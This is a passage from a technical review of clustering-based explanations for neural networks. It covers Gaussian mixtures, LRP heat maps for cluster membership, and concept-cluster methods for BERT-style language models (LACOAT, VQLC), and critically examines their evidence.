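Stano and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each unit separately, which takes six numbers per unit. Recent methods also simplify the Gaussians. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026) describes stretches of a signal with 8, 16 or 32 Gaussians and estimates only their variances, which in 512 dimensions would take 512 numbers per Gaussian. It also keeps the distance to the nearest prototype alongside the memberships, which preserves information about unfamiliar inputs. Gaussians with only variances ignore correlations between dimensions, so if beaks and feathers normally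 contribute together, a prediction based on feathers alone may still look ordinary. *From Directions to Regions* (2026), which fits mixtures to the activations of language models, lets each Gaussian stretch along a small set of learned directions. With ten directions in 512 dimensions, that would take roughly 5,600 numbers per Gaussian.

Using Gaussians with simpler covariances does not solve the problem of very small groups. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, clustered relevance scores in data sets where the smallest group had 8 of 800 training images. They used spectral clustering, which needs no covariances, and found that it still performed poorly with such imbalance and with complex cues.

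### Errors from the attribution method

PCX treats relevance scores as data, but they are estimates. For example, a later unit might compute $\max(0,\, a + b - 5)$ from two activations. With $a = 3$ and $b = 1.9$, its output is 0 and both activations have zero relevance. With $b = 2.1$, its output is 0.1, and a common rule (activation times gradient) gives $a$ a relevance of 3 and $b$ a relevance of 2.1, while the constant accounts for the remaining −5. The input and output have hardly changed, but the two relevance vectors could easily fall into different clusters.

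The choice of rule also matters in practice. Using the same EfficientNet and the same images, Dreyer and colleagues assigned 71.3% of images to the right species with one version of layer-wise relevance propagation and 50.2% with another. They chose the version with the better overall results. Heydari and colleagues also got the best results with that version when they removed feature maps and measured the change in the output. Ranking the maps by activation was only slightly better than ranking them at random. But they note that tests based on object location favour other versions.

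A prototype can even be an artefact of how relevance scores are calculated. Heydari and colleagues divided the car detections into four clusters: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurred cars. The blurred cars made up 11% of the training examples, and their prototype had a cosine similarity of −0.98 with the average for all cars, so almost every feature map had the opposite sign. Heydari and colleagues see this as a sign of poor image quality and suggest warning users about detections in that cluster. A simpler explanation may be that the network's outputs for blurred cars were negative. Relevance scores of this kind add up approximately to the network's output, which, before conversion to a probability, is negative whenever the detector considers a car less likely than not. Negative outputs would change the sign of the relevance scores even if the network recognised blurred cars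 by the same features as other cars. The warning would still be useful, but the cluster would reflect low confidence rather than a separate way of recognising cars.

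## Tracing cluster membership back to the input

A membership level of 0.9 shows that an input is closer to one cluster's centre than to any other, and a picture of the medoid shows what a typical member looks like, but neither shows which parts of the input put it in that cluster. A photograph may fall into a cluster of horses because of the horse, the grass or the white border around the picture, and the medoid may contain all three. *Cluster Paths* (2025), which groups images by the clusters they pass through, acknowledges that someone still has to look at each group to work out what its images have in common. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) write in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* that a prototype does little to show which features count for or against the output in a particular case, such as one near a decision boundary. Yeganejou's saliency maps don't show why an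 input belongs to a cluster, because they explain the class scores of medoids rather than memberships.

In *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* (2019, revised 2021), Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues found a way to compute such a heat map for cluster membership. They rewrote the clustering as a small neural network so that methods for explaining neural networks would work on it too.

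### Membership as the output of a network

Write $D_k = \lVert x - v_k \rVert^2$ for the squared distance from a point $x$ to centre $v_k$. The derivation in the 2019 version starts from a soft assignment,

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(-\beta D_c)}{\sum_k \exp(-\beta D_k)},$$

where the stiffness $\beta$ controls how decisive the memberships are. This is the same as a Gaussian mixture of equally weighted round clouds with variance $1/(2\beta)$.

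The evidence for membership in cluster $c$ is the log-odds, the logarithm of $p_c/(1-p_c)$. It is 0 when the membership is 0.5 and grows without limit as the membership approaches 1. Since $1-p_c$ is the sum of the other clusters' memberships, the denominators cancel, and dividing by the numerator leaves

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = -\log \sum_{k \neq c} \exp\big(-\beta\,(D_k - D_c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is $\beta$ times a soft minimum of the differences $D_k - D_c$. The smallest difference contributes the largest term to the sum, so the nearest rival centre largely determines the result. With only one rival, the soft minimum equals the difference.

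Each difference is also simpler than it looks:

$$D_k - D_c = 2\,(v_c - v_k)\cdot x + \lVert v_k \rVert^2 - \lVert v_c \rVert^2.$$

Both squared distances contain $\lVert x \rVert^2$, which cancels, leaving a weighted sum of the features of $x$ plus a constant. A unit in a neural network computes the same kind of sum, so the clustering can be written as a two-layer network. The first layer has one unit $h_k = w_k \cdot x + b_k$ for each rival cluster, with weights $w_k = 2(v_c - v_k)$, and the second takes the soft minimum. The weights come directly from the cluster centres, so the network needs no training and reproduces the memberships exactly.

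For the centres (0,0) and (4,0), the point (1,0) has squared distances of 1 and 9. The unit has weights (−8, 0) and a constant of 16, so its output is −8 × 1 + 16 = 8, which equals the difference between the squared distances. With a stiffness of 0.5, the log-odds are 4 and the membership in the first cluster is $1/(1+e^{-4}) = 0.98$, as in the earlier mixture with a standard deviation of 1.

The 2021 version focuses on ordinary k-means and uses a plain minimum, which is positive whenever $x$ belongs to cluster $c$. Either way, the network tests one cluster against the rest. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022), which applies the method to stock-market data, notes that a full rewriting needs one network per cluster.

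The squared terms cancel only if all clusters use the same distance measure. In Gustafson-Kessel clustering, each cluster has its own matrix for measuring distance, so a squared term remains and the units are no longer linear. In fuzzy c-means, the log-odds depend on ratios of distances instead of differences, but the nearest centre still has the highest membership, so the k-means network correctly identifies the top cluster. The same is true of deep embedded clustering. Kauffmann and colleagues found no equivalent network for its t-distribution memberships, though these approach those of k-means as the clusters move apart.

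### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Now that the clustering is a network, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind some of Yeganejou's saliency maps, can trace the evidence for membership back to the input, layer by layer:

1. Start with the evidence for the cluster, $f_c$, which is the log-odds or, in the 2021 version, the minimum.
2. Divide it among the rivals, with most going to the nearest: $R_k = \dfrac{\exp(-\beta h_k)}{\sum_{l \neq c} \exp(-\beta h_l)}\, f_c$.
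3. Divide each rival's share among the features of $x$ in proportion to $(x_i - m_{ik})\,w_{ik}$, where $m_k$ is the midpoint between $v_c$ and $v_k$. Add up what each feature receives from all the rivals.
4. If the features are themselves activations in a network, divide the relevance of each unit $k$ among the units $j$ below it in proportion to $a_j w_{jk}$, the activation times the weight.
5. Repeat step 4 down to the pixels and show the results as a heat map.

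The midpoint in step 3 is a neutral reference because it is equally close to both centres. A feature gets credit for moving the input from the midpoint towards $v_c$. With just two clusters, this credit is the feature's Shapley value, a game-theory measure that averages the feature's effect over every order in which the features can be switched from their reference values to their actual ones.

Adding a third centre at (0,4) to the example shows how the steps work. The squared distance from the point (1,0) to this centre is 17, so the two differences are 8 and 16, and the log-odds fall slightly to 3.98. Step 2 assigns 98.2% of the log-odds to the rival at (4,0) and 1.8% to the rival at (0,4). Each rival differs from the cluster's own centre in only one feature, so step 3 assigns 3.91 to the first feature and 0.07 to the second. The point is in this cluster almost entirely because its first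 feature is far from 4.

Step 4 can produce extreme numbers when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 3 from one unit below and −2 from another, those two units get 300% and −200% of its relevance. Kauffmann and colleagues used a variant that multiplies positive weights by $1+\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the contributions count as 3.75 and −2, and the shares become 214% and −114%. Delzer and Bender explain that the total relevance should ideally stay the same from layer to layer. In practice, the constants in each layer may absorb some of it.

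### Heat maps for digits, texts and photographs

In the 2019 version, Kauffmann and colleagues made one cluster per digit in MNIST by averaging the images of each class. Assigning new images to the nearest average was right only 63% of the time, but versions with ten points per cluster or with a trained feature network exceeded 90%. For a 3, the heat maps emphasised two areas at the left edge that would turn the digit into an 8 if filled in. They could also split a heat map by rival cluster. The part of the map for a 0 that came from the rival 1 showed a vertical bar, and the part for a 3 that came from the rival 5 showed the top of the digit, which is detail a medoid can't give.

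They also clustered messages from 20 mailing lists and passed the relevance back to individual words. The clusters matched the lists poorly, with an adjusted Rand index (agreement corrected for chance) of 32%, compared with 45% for a model fitted to the true lists. Yet the highlighted words often made sense. One cluster contained a message about Windows software and another from a for-sale list, and the method highlighted "version" and related words such as "DOS" in both. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the clusters are better than the index suggests. But they base this on a handful of selected messages, and any two texts in a cluster will share some words that seem to explain the grouping.

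For deep features, they used VGG-16, whose convolutional layers form five blocks. For each picture, they treated the activations at each position in a block as a point and grouped these points into eight clusters. In a painting of dogs playing poker, the clusters after block 3 covered edges at various angles, the green background and the texture of fur. After block 5, one cluster covered the lamp, another a painting on the wall and another the dogs. Because the clusters group positions within a single picture, they show what the network separates in a scene, not which training examples it treats alike.

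One test measured how well four such heat maps per picture matched the object outlines that people had drawn on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues' method did best after every block except the last, where a variant of NetDissect, a method trained on labelled concepts, beat it. Kauffmann and colleagues' method scored highest at the earlier blocks, probably because colour and texture fill out an object's shape better than the abstract features of late layers. Matching an outline is useful for summarising a picture, but it does not show that the heat map explains the clustering correctly.

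### Restoring the most relevant features first

Kauffmann and colleagues tested correctness more directly in another experiment, which clustered whole images by their deep features. They clustered 5,000 photographs from the STL-10 collection in two ways, with k-means on the last block of a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and with SCAN, which learns features and then clusters, both without labels. They computed the relevance of the 256 feature maps after block 3, set all the maps to zero, and restored them one by one from most to least relevant. The score is the percentage of steps at which the image was in its original cluster, so a higher score means a better ranking.

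| Clustering | Random order | Squared activation | Effect of removing each map | Integrated gradients | Kauffmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, 10 clusters | 50.52 | 66.66 | 75.30 | 66.99 | 77.93 |
| k-means, 100 clusters | 32.42 | 53.34 | 48.78 | 41.85 | 65.09 |
| k-means, 1,000 clusters | 27.32 | 50.36 | 46.63 | 38.85 | 52.38 |
| SCAN, 10 clusters | 58.66 | 68.54 | 75.69 | 70.84 | 85.76 |
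| SCAN, 100 clusters | 38.72 | 49.02 | 31.77 | 25.52 | 55.38 |
| SCAN, 1,000 clusters | 22.98 | 32.45 | 9.28 | 6.83 | 23.40 |

Integrated gradients adds up the gradient of the output along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. The new method beats it and the other alternatives in five of the six rows, leading the next best by up to 12 points. In the sixth row, the new method does no better than a random order. Kauffmann and colleagues report that it ranks first there with a larger $\gamma$, but they chose that value using the same score.

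The squared activations ignore the cluster centres, so comparing them with the new method shows whether the clustering adds anything. With 1,000 k-means clusters, they score within about two points of the new method, so restoring the strongest maps first accounts for most of the score there. With 100 clusters the gap is 12 points, so the clustering must have contributed something. The new method scored highest in 14 of the benchmark's 16 combinations of data and clustering, which also cover wine measurements and customer records, but often by only a point or two.

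The test stops at block 3, so it doesn't check the remaining steps down to the pixels. The 2019 version tested pixels on MNIST by replacing the most relevant ones first and measuring how fast the evidence for the cluster fell. The method beat two fast gradient methods but lost to two slower ones, which had an advantage because they used the same reference image as the test.

### Objections to relevance heat maps

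A heat map can look right even if it has little to do with the network. An edge detector, for example, also outlines the object in a photograph. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a check for this, proposed by Adebayo and colleagues, that replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the heat maps before and after. If a map hardly changes, it reflects little of what those layers learned.

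Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, examined eight methods that pass relevance backwards using modified rules. They found that explanations from seven of them, including LRP and the two others that Yeganejou used, did not depend on the weights of the later layers. The exception was DeepLIFT. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already argued that LRP maps for image networks don't distinguish one class from another and mostly reflect which units were active.

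A small example shows how this can happen when a rule uses only positive weights. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to that unit's neighbour. If all the relevance starts on the left unit, the split between left and right is 67% to 33% after one layer, 56% to 44% after two, and 50.6% to 49.4% after four. If it all starts on the right, the split after four layers is 49.4% to 50.6%, which gives practically the same heat map. Such maps would be useless for explaining clusters, because the map for one cluster would look like the map for any other.

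Kauffmann and colleagues' rule keeps the negative weights, which should reduce the problem. Their heat maps of the poker scene differ clearly from cluster to cluster, but they would differ to some extent even if the rule didn't use the weights, because in the 2019 version the relevance for each cluster starts only from the positions that belong to it. A better test would be to compare the maps for two competing clusters from the same starting position.

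The theory behind LRP has also been criticized. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) derives one LRP rule from deep Taylor decomposition, which approximates each unit's relevance by a linear function around a chosen root point. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) proves that if the root points may depend on the layer's input, the theory can justify almost any explanation. Kauffmann and colleagues relied on deep Taylor decomposition in 2019. In 2021 they added the link to Shapley values. This gives the clustering layers a firmer theoretical basis in special cases but does not cover the feature network underneath.

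In reply, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), whose authors include developers of LRP, criticises the randomisation check. The check does have obvious weaknesses. A method that produced pure noise would pass, because its maps would change completely every time. Randomising the top layers also leaves the activations below them intact, so even a correct map may keep part of its shape. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) cites earlier experiments to argue that LRP gives faithful relevance scores for hidden units, the scores that PCX clusters.

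Recent work treats the randomisation check as one piece of evidence among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) ran it on its own variant of LRP and found the maps insensitive to the last three layers of VGG-16, which it attributes to matrices without negative weights. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random rather than from the top down, and also shuffles the input pixels. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) separates sensitivity to the learned weights from faithfulness to the model's behaviour, and tests both against control conditions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) provides a checklist that includes a randomisation check, a measure of faithfulness and a measure of stability. It warns that a method largely insensitive to the weights should not be the only support for strong claims about a model's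 reasoning. The evidence for the cluster heat maps is incomplete by these standards. Kauffmann and colleagues measured faithfulness and argued mathematically for continuity, but did not randomise any weights.

### Why this cluster, and why this label

Even a perfectly reliable heat map of this kind shows only why the input is in this cluster rather than the nearest other cluster. Suppose the plane in the running example is the last hidden layer of a classifier that outputs "cat" whenever the second activation is above 0.5. The points (1,0) and (1,1) both have log-odds of 4 for the first cluster, and in both cases the first activation gets all the relevance. But the classifier outputs "cat" only for (1,1), because of the second activation, which has no relevance for the clustering. The outlier (1,100) also gets the same relevance scores, so the heat map doesn't reveal that it is an outlier,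 and neither did the mixture probability.

The nearest rival may also have the same label. If one cluster contains horses facing left and another contains horses facing right, the heat map for a horse will emphasise the features that show its direction and may leave out all those that make it a horse. Taking the soft minimum only over clusters with a different label would fix this, and the rewriting allows it without any other change. The choice of rivals would still depend on the number of clusters, so a heat map can change when the analyst asks for 20 clusters instead of 10, even though the classifier is the same.

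Applying the randomisation check to the classifier shows the gap. Replacing all the weights after the clustered layer with random numbers would make the network's answers useless, but the activations at that layer, the clusters, the memberships and the heat maps would not change.

This matters less when the clusters replace the final layers, as Yeganejou proposed. The nearest cluster then determines the label, so a map of membership explains the actual decision, at least when the clusters are round and relevance can pass through the compression step, as it can with principal component analysis. To explain the original network's answer, an analyst could compute two sets of relevance scores at the clustered layer, one for cluster membership and one for the class score. If the two sets largely agree, the features that put the input in its cluster also produced its label. In the cat example,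 they would not overlap.

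## Clusters of word representations in language models

A language model produces an activation vector for every word at each layer, whereas an image classifier produces one per picture. BERT, which Google released in 2018, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per word. A 20-word sentence gives 20 points in each layer's latent space. Each layer also mixes in information from the surrounding words, so the same word has a different vector in each sentence. Clustering therefore groups individual occurrences of words. For example, some occurrences of "trump" may fall into a cluster of verbs and others into a cluster of surnames.

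### Latent concept analysis

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, clustered such vectors to find which categories BERT had learned from ordinary text, before any training for a particular task. They took 250,000 sentences from news articles and removed function words (such as "the"), words that occurred only once, and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 word occurrences.

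They grouped these with Ward's method, which builds a hierarchy by joining clusters, like the single-linkage clustering that Xu and colleagues applied to voices. At each step it joins the pair whose union adds least to the total squared distance between points and their centres. For clusters $A$ and $B$ with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members, the increase is

$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\lVert v_A - v_B \rVert^2.$$

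Merging two single words at a distance of 2 adds 2 to the total, whereas merging two clusters of ten words whose centres are only 1 apart adds 5, so the single words merge first. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 clusters by trial because two standard indices gave unreliable results. They used only a small part of the news data because comparing all pairs of points takes a lot of memory, about 400 gigabytes for 200,000 vectors.

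Three annotators then examined 279 of the last layer's clusters, along with the sentences the words came from. They judged 243 of them (87.1%) meaningful, with an agreement of 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A cluster counted as meaningful if its words shared a meaning, grammatical role or spelling. Dalvi and colleagues report no ratings for random groups of words, so some of the 87% may reflect how readily people find similarities in any group of words.

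Some distinctions are too fine to be accidental, though. Two neighbouring clusters contain decimal numbers such as 9.6, but one has percentages and the other has sums of money. Dalvi and colleagues also automatically compared all 1,000 clusters with existing linguistic categories, counting a match if at least 90% of a cluster's words belonged to the category. Parts of speech matched 30% of the clusters, capitalisation matched 23%, and no other category matched more than about 10%. Words in the same cluster tended to share spelling or basic meaning in the early layers and grammatical properties in the later ones.

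To label more text, Dalvi and colleagues first assigned each new word to the cluster with the nearest centre, but this worked poorly because the clusters had irregular shapes. They then trained a logistic regression classifier, which has the same form as a network's output layer. It computes a score $w_j \cdot h + b_j$ for each cluster $j$ from a word's vector $h$, then applies softmax. If $v_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$, setting $w_j = 2v_j$ and $b_j = -\lVert v_j \rVert^2$ makes the cluster with the nearest centre the most probable. Training can adjust these values to suit the size and shape of the clusters, so the classifier can do at least as well as the nearest-centre rule. Its precision on held-out data was 75%, which they raised by keeping only assignments with a probability above 0.97.

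### From a sentence to an explanation

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models*, turned this analysis into a method for explaining single predictions, latent concept attribution or LACOAT:

1. Run the training texts through the classifier and cluster the word vectors at each layer with Ward's method. To save memory, leave out words that occur fewer than five times and use at most 20 random occurrences of each of the others.
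2. For a new text, compute each word's relevance to the prediction with integrated gradients, and keep the top words that together account for half of the total.
3. Assign each of these words to a cluster with a logistic regression classifier trained on the clustered vectors.
4. Give ChatGPT the new text and the members of the cluster, and ask for the most prominent relation among them. ChatGPT sees neither the network's prediction nor the correct label.

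They applied it to four tasks: tagging words with their part of speech, detecting toxic comments, judging whether film reviews are positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (the inference task). They trained BERT and two relatives, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, on each task, and used 600 clusters for the first two tasks and 400 for the others. They also tested Llama 2, a larger model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on film reviews and toxicity by prompting it without further training, and used 200 clusters for toxicity.

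When BERT classifies a whole text, it adds an artificial classification token at the start, and its output layer uses only that token's final vector. This token therefore gets all the relevance at the last layer, and its cluster typically consists of the classification tokens of training sentences, each representing a whole sentence. Yu and colleagues found these last-layer clusters the most informative and based most of their analysis on them.

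BERT, for example, classified a negative film review containing the phrase "laughing stock" as positive. At the last layer, the review's classification token fell into a cluster with those of other reviews. Yu and colleagues displayed five of these reviews at random, some favourable ("manages to charm") and others not ("never quite lives up to its promise"). ChatGPT replied that there was no clear relation between the sentences. Yu and colleagues regard the mixed cluster and this reply as signs that the prediction might be wrong.

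Yu and colleagues then used a program that searches for small changes in wording that alter a prediction. It replaced "laughing" with "kidding", and BERT then correctly classified the review as negative. The review also moved to another cluster, whose members, according to ChatGPT, "all express negative opinions and criticisms". (An appendix gives the labels reversed, apparently by mistake.) They suggest that BERT had not learned what "laughing stock" means. But the evidence for this comes from changing the word, not from the clusters, because the last-layer explanation applies to the review as a whole and does not identify "laughing".

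### Hard membership and the mapping step

To test step 3, Yu and colleagues trained the mapper on 90% of the clustered vectors and checked how often it found the right cluster for the rest. Each cell below gives the mapper's accuracy as a percentage, first for its top choice and then for its top five.

| Network and task | Layer 0 | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, parts of speech | 100, 100 | 97.76, 99.83 | 84.19, 99.05 |
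| BERT, film reviews | 100, 100 | 96.44, 99.89 | 68.24, 94.24 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 99.95, 100 | 97.35, 99.82 | 70.83, 95.67 |
| XLM-RoBERTa, film reviews | 100, 100 | 98.90, 99.96 | 55.30, 91.74 |
| Llama 2, film reviews | 97.55, 97.55 | 61.86, 95.03 | 66.47, 94.88 |

Layer 0 is easy for the smaller networks because a word's vector there hardly depends on its context, and other occurrences of the same word are usually in the mapper's training data. Llama 2's score at layer 0 is probably an artefact. Yu and colleagues clustered only the last token of each prompt for this model. That token was presumably always the same, so its vectors would be identical before the first layer adds context. Clustering them could produce one huge cluster and hundreds of tiny ones, which would explain why five guesses did no better than one.

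At the last layer, which is used for most explanations, the mapper picks the wrong cluster for about a third of the BERT vectors from film reviews. Yu and colleagues say the clusters lie close together there. The number of clusters may also contribute to the errors. A network that has learned to separate positive from negative reviews may place its classification tokens in two large groups, which Ward's method would still have to split into many clusters. The boundaries between clusters within a group would be largely arbitrary, and so would the five sentences a reader sees. Clustering a second sample of the training data would show whether the same sentences stay together.

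LACOAT uses hard cluster membership, assigning each word only to the mapper's first choice. For BERT on film reviews, the first choice is the right cluster 68% of the time, and the right cluster is among the first two choices 83% of the time, so the second choice is often worth knowing. Suppose the mapper gives a review a probability of 0.42 for a cluster of praise for actors and 0.40 for a cluster of complaints about plots. The reader sees only the praise, although the mapper has computed both probabilities. Dalvi and colleagues' threshold of 0.97 would have left this review unassigned. Printing the probabilities would reveal close calls like this one but, as with a Gaussian mixture, would not reveal unfamiliar inputs.

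### Do the clusters follow the network's classes?

Yu and colleagues labelled a cluster with a class if more than 90% of its members came from texts of that class. For film reviews, this labelled 78% of last-layer clusters in BERT, 95% in RoBERTa, 94% in XLM-RoBERTa and 67% in Llama 2. They then counted how often a training text's most relevant vector was in a cluster labelled with the network's prediction. For film reviews, the figure was 99% with each of the three smaller networks and 71% with Llama 2. This is the closest of their measurements to fidelity, but it covers only training texts, and Liu and Arık's surrogate also matched its network perfectly on training texts.

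On the inference task, none of BERT's 400 last-layer clusters had a class label, compared with 58% of XLM-RoBERTa's and 82% of RoBERTa's. Yu and colleagues suggest that BERT may not have captured the task, but its accuracy was 84.00%, almost the same as XLM-RoBERTa's 84.54%. Since BERT computed its answers from last-layer vectors, those vectors must contain the information needed for the task, probably in directions that vary too little to affect the distances between points.

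### People and language models as namers

A list of members is rarely enough to determine what a cluster is about. Dalvi and colleagues describe one cluster as female roles because it contains "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" along with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". They see a possible bias because it also includes "housekeeping" from a headline about welfare staff that doesn't mention women. But "people and work in the home" would fit these words just as well, and "housekeeping" would be expected in such a cluster. Checking whether "Dad" and "butler" are also in the cluster would help to decide between the two names.

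Naming clusters by hand is slow. The tool *ConceptX* (2022) automatically labels clusters that match known linguistic categories, and people name the rest. LACOAT leaves the description entirely to ChatGPT. In the part-of-speech task, ChatGPT gets only a list of the cluster's words, without the sentences they came from, so it could not have distinguished Dalvi and colleagues' percentages from their sums of money.

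Yu and colleagues had people rate the clusters and the descriptions. The table shows the majority or average judgements for 50 predictions, 28 of which were correct.

| Question | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the cluster related to the input? | 28 yes, 0 no | 20 yes, 2 no |
| Does the cluster help explain the prediction? | 27 helps, 1 neutral | 17 helps, 5 neutral |
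| Does the description help? | 16 helps, 10 neutral, 2 hinders | 1 helps, 19 neutral, 2 hinders |
| Does the description fit the cluster? | 17 yes, 11 no | 5 yes, 17 no |

People liked the clusters much better than the descriptions. Only 22 of the 50 descriptions were accurate, and only 5 of 22 were accurate for wrong predictions. For most wrong predictions, ChatGPT wrote that the cluster had no relation to the new text. This may be partly because the prompt includes instructions to relate the cluster to the new text as well as summarise the cluster. Such a reply may be true but useless as a description of the cluster.

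The cluster ratings are also limited as evidence, because two film reviews are nearly always related in some way and nobody rated a randomly chosen cluster for comparison. In another test, annotators ranked LACOAT at least as high as two other methods for 89% of the texts, but ties counted in LACOAT's favour, and annotators saw three layers for LACOAT and only one for each of the other methods.

Two of the published examples show that a fluent description can leave out the useful part of a cluster. In one, the network tagged the adjective "deputy" as a noun. The cluster's mix of nouns and adjectives was a good clue to the mistake, but ChatGPT described all the words as nouns. In the other, RoBERTa classified a harmless comment containing religious and cultural terms as toxic. The cluster was full of insults and slurs, but ChatGPT described its common theme as religion and culture.

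When Yu and colleagues also told ChatGPT the predicted label, it explained how the text, the cluster and the label fitted together, even when the label was wrong.

By some measures, newer language models write better cluster names. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025), human annotators found 95.8% of GPT-4o's names acceptable when the prompts were tailored to the task, and they preferred its names to human-written ones for 83.2% of meaning-based clusters. But people can accept a name because it sounds right. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may confidently name a group of words that occur together for superficial reasons, and that a second model shown the same evidence may approve the name. The paper guards against this by comparing the model's names with names that people write independently from the same evidence.

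A stricter test is whether someone can use a name to pick out the cluster's members. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 64 clusters of texts, using texts near each centre and counterexamples from neighbouring clusters. A language model then matched new texts to the 64 names and was right 56% of the time, compared with 1.6% for guessing. Many of the errors may have involved texts near the cluster boundaries, since the names were based on the most central texts.

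*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) tests cluster names against the network's activations. For each unit in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 language model, it groups the texts that strongly activate the unit into five clusters and has Gemini 1.5 Pro name each one. It then generates new texts that fit each name and measures how often the unit responds more strongly to them than to ordinary texts. The names scored 0.65 on average, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.52 for names taken from other units and 0.54 for names of random groups of sentences.

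The best of each unit's five names scored 0.85, but the best of five borrowed names scored 0.65, so picking the best raises the score considerably by itself. Even a name that passes such a test may be too narrow. *FADE* (2025) describes a feature that reacts strongly to the word "each" but also to many unrelated words. The name "the word 'each'" would correctly describe only part of what activates it.

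### Removing a cluster from the prediction

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the clusters affect the network's predictions. They subtracted the cluster's centre from the classification token's last-layer vector in RoBERTa and ran the rest of the network on the result. The prediction changed for 43.98% of film reviews, 46.44% of comments in the toxicity task and 8.83% of sentence pairs in the inference task. Subtracting a random vector of the same length changed less than 0.6% of predictions in every task.

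These results are weaker evidence than they look because the comparison is uneven. A vector is usually close to the centre of its own cluster, so subtracting the centre may leave very little of it. If the vector is (10, 3) and the centre is (10, 2), only (0, 1) remains. The network might then give nearly the same answer to every review, which would change about half of the predictions in a task with two balanced classes. A random vector in 768 dimensions, by contrast, typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any particular direction that the output layer uses. A fairer control would subtract the centre of another cluster with the same class label. If that changed as many predictions, the effect would come from the class rather than the particular cluster in the explanation.

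*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) replaces the subtraction with an orthogonal projection, which removes only the part of $h$ that points in the direction of the centre $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v.$$

This is more precise in principle, but the result is much the same when a vector points in almost the same direction as its centre. In the example above, the projection leaves (−0.19, 0.96).

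### A learned codebook

Ward's method needs too much memory for large data sets. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) avoids this by running k-means first and then merging the resulting centres hierarchically. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) instead train a small network, VQLC, to do the clustering. An encoder transforms each vector, the network selects the nearest of about 400 centres in its codebook, and a decoder approximates the original vector from that centre. Each centre is a running average of the points assigned to it, and centres that go unused for too long move to points that the codebook represents badly.

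Liu and Arık's deep embedded clustering also moves the points during training, but only after discarding the decoder. Keeping the decoder helps VQLC preserve the information in the original vectors. VQLC still uses hard cluster assignment, which means each word is assigned only to its nearest centre.

VQLC took about 9 minutes and 2.5 gigabytes of memory for 500,000 word vectors, and k-means took about 7 minutes and 17.5 gigabytes. LACOAT took 3.5 hours for 100,000 vectors. It used 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 vectors and failed on larger sets.

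Yu, Garg and colleagues compared the explanations by removing the assigned cluster's direction by projection and measuring how much the network's confidence in its prediction changed. They treated a bigger change as a sign of a better cluster. Each cell gives the change for VQLC, k-means and LACOAT.

| Task | RoBERTa | Llama 2 (7B) | Qwen2.5 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 4 classes | 0.726, 0.718, 0.722 | 0.028, 0.010, 0.026 | 0.195, 0.203, 0.196 |
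| Film reviews, 2 classes | 0.493, 0.499, 0.484 | 0.060, 0.023, 0.041 | 0.090, 0.063, 0.063 |
| Toxicity, 2 classes | 0.466, 0.483, 0.481 | 0.123, 0.050, 0.080 | 0.168, 0.157, 0.167 |

The RoBERTa results don't distinguish between the methods. A network whose confidence falls from almost 1 to chance loses about 0.75 with four classes and 0.5 with two. RoBERTa's losses are close to these values with all three methods, so the projection probably removes nearly everything the output layer needs, whichever clustering supplies the direction.

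VQLC does better than the other methods in five of the six comparisons on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, open models from 2023 and 2024 that are small by current standards. But most of the changes are small. On news topics, removing VQLC's cluster changes Llama 2's confidence by less than 0.03, so the cluster's direction has little effect on how sure the model is. In a separate test on a newer Qwen model, VQLC's clusters also produce larger changes than single features from a sparse autoencoder, another way of breaking activations into parts.

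Yu, Garg and colleagues also used three language models as judges to rank the explanations for 50 texts in each of 12 combinations of task and network. VQLC had the best average rank in eight. On Llama 2, VQLC produced the largest change in confidence on all three tasks, but the judges ranked k-means highest for news topics and LACOAT highest for the other two. A cluster can therefore seem to fit a prediction well but influence it less than another cluster does. The judges also received the predicted and correct labels, which may have led them to rank clusters higher when their words suited the label, much as ChatGPT produced a justification for whatever label it received.

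## Clusters built into the network during training

When researchers cluster the activations of a trained network, the clusters take no part in the network's computation. *This Looks Like That* (2018) argues that, for this reason, prototypes found this way are not always faithful to the network's decisions. The alternative is to train a network that computes its class scores from distances to centres. Training then moves the centres to positions that help classify the examples, and an explanation can cite the distances the network used to compute its scores.

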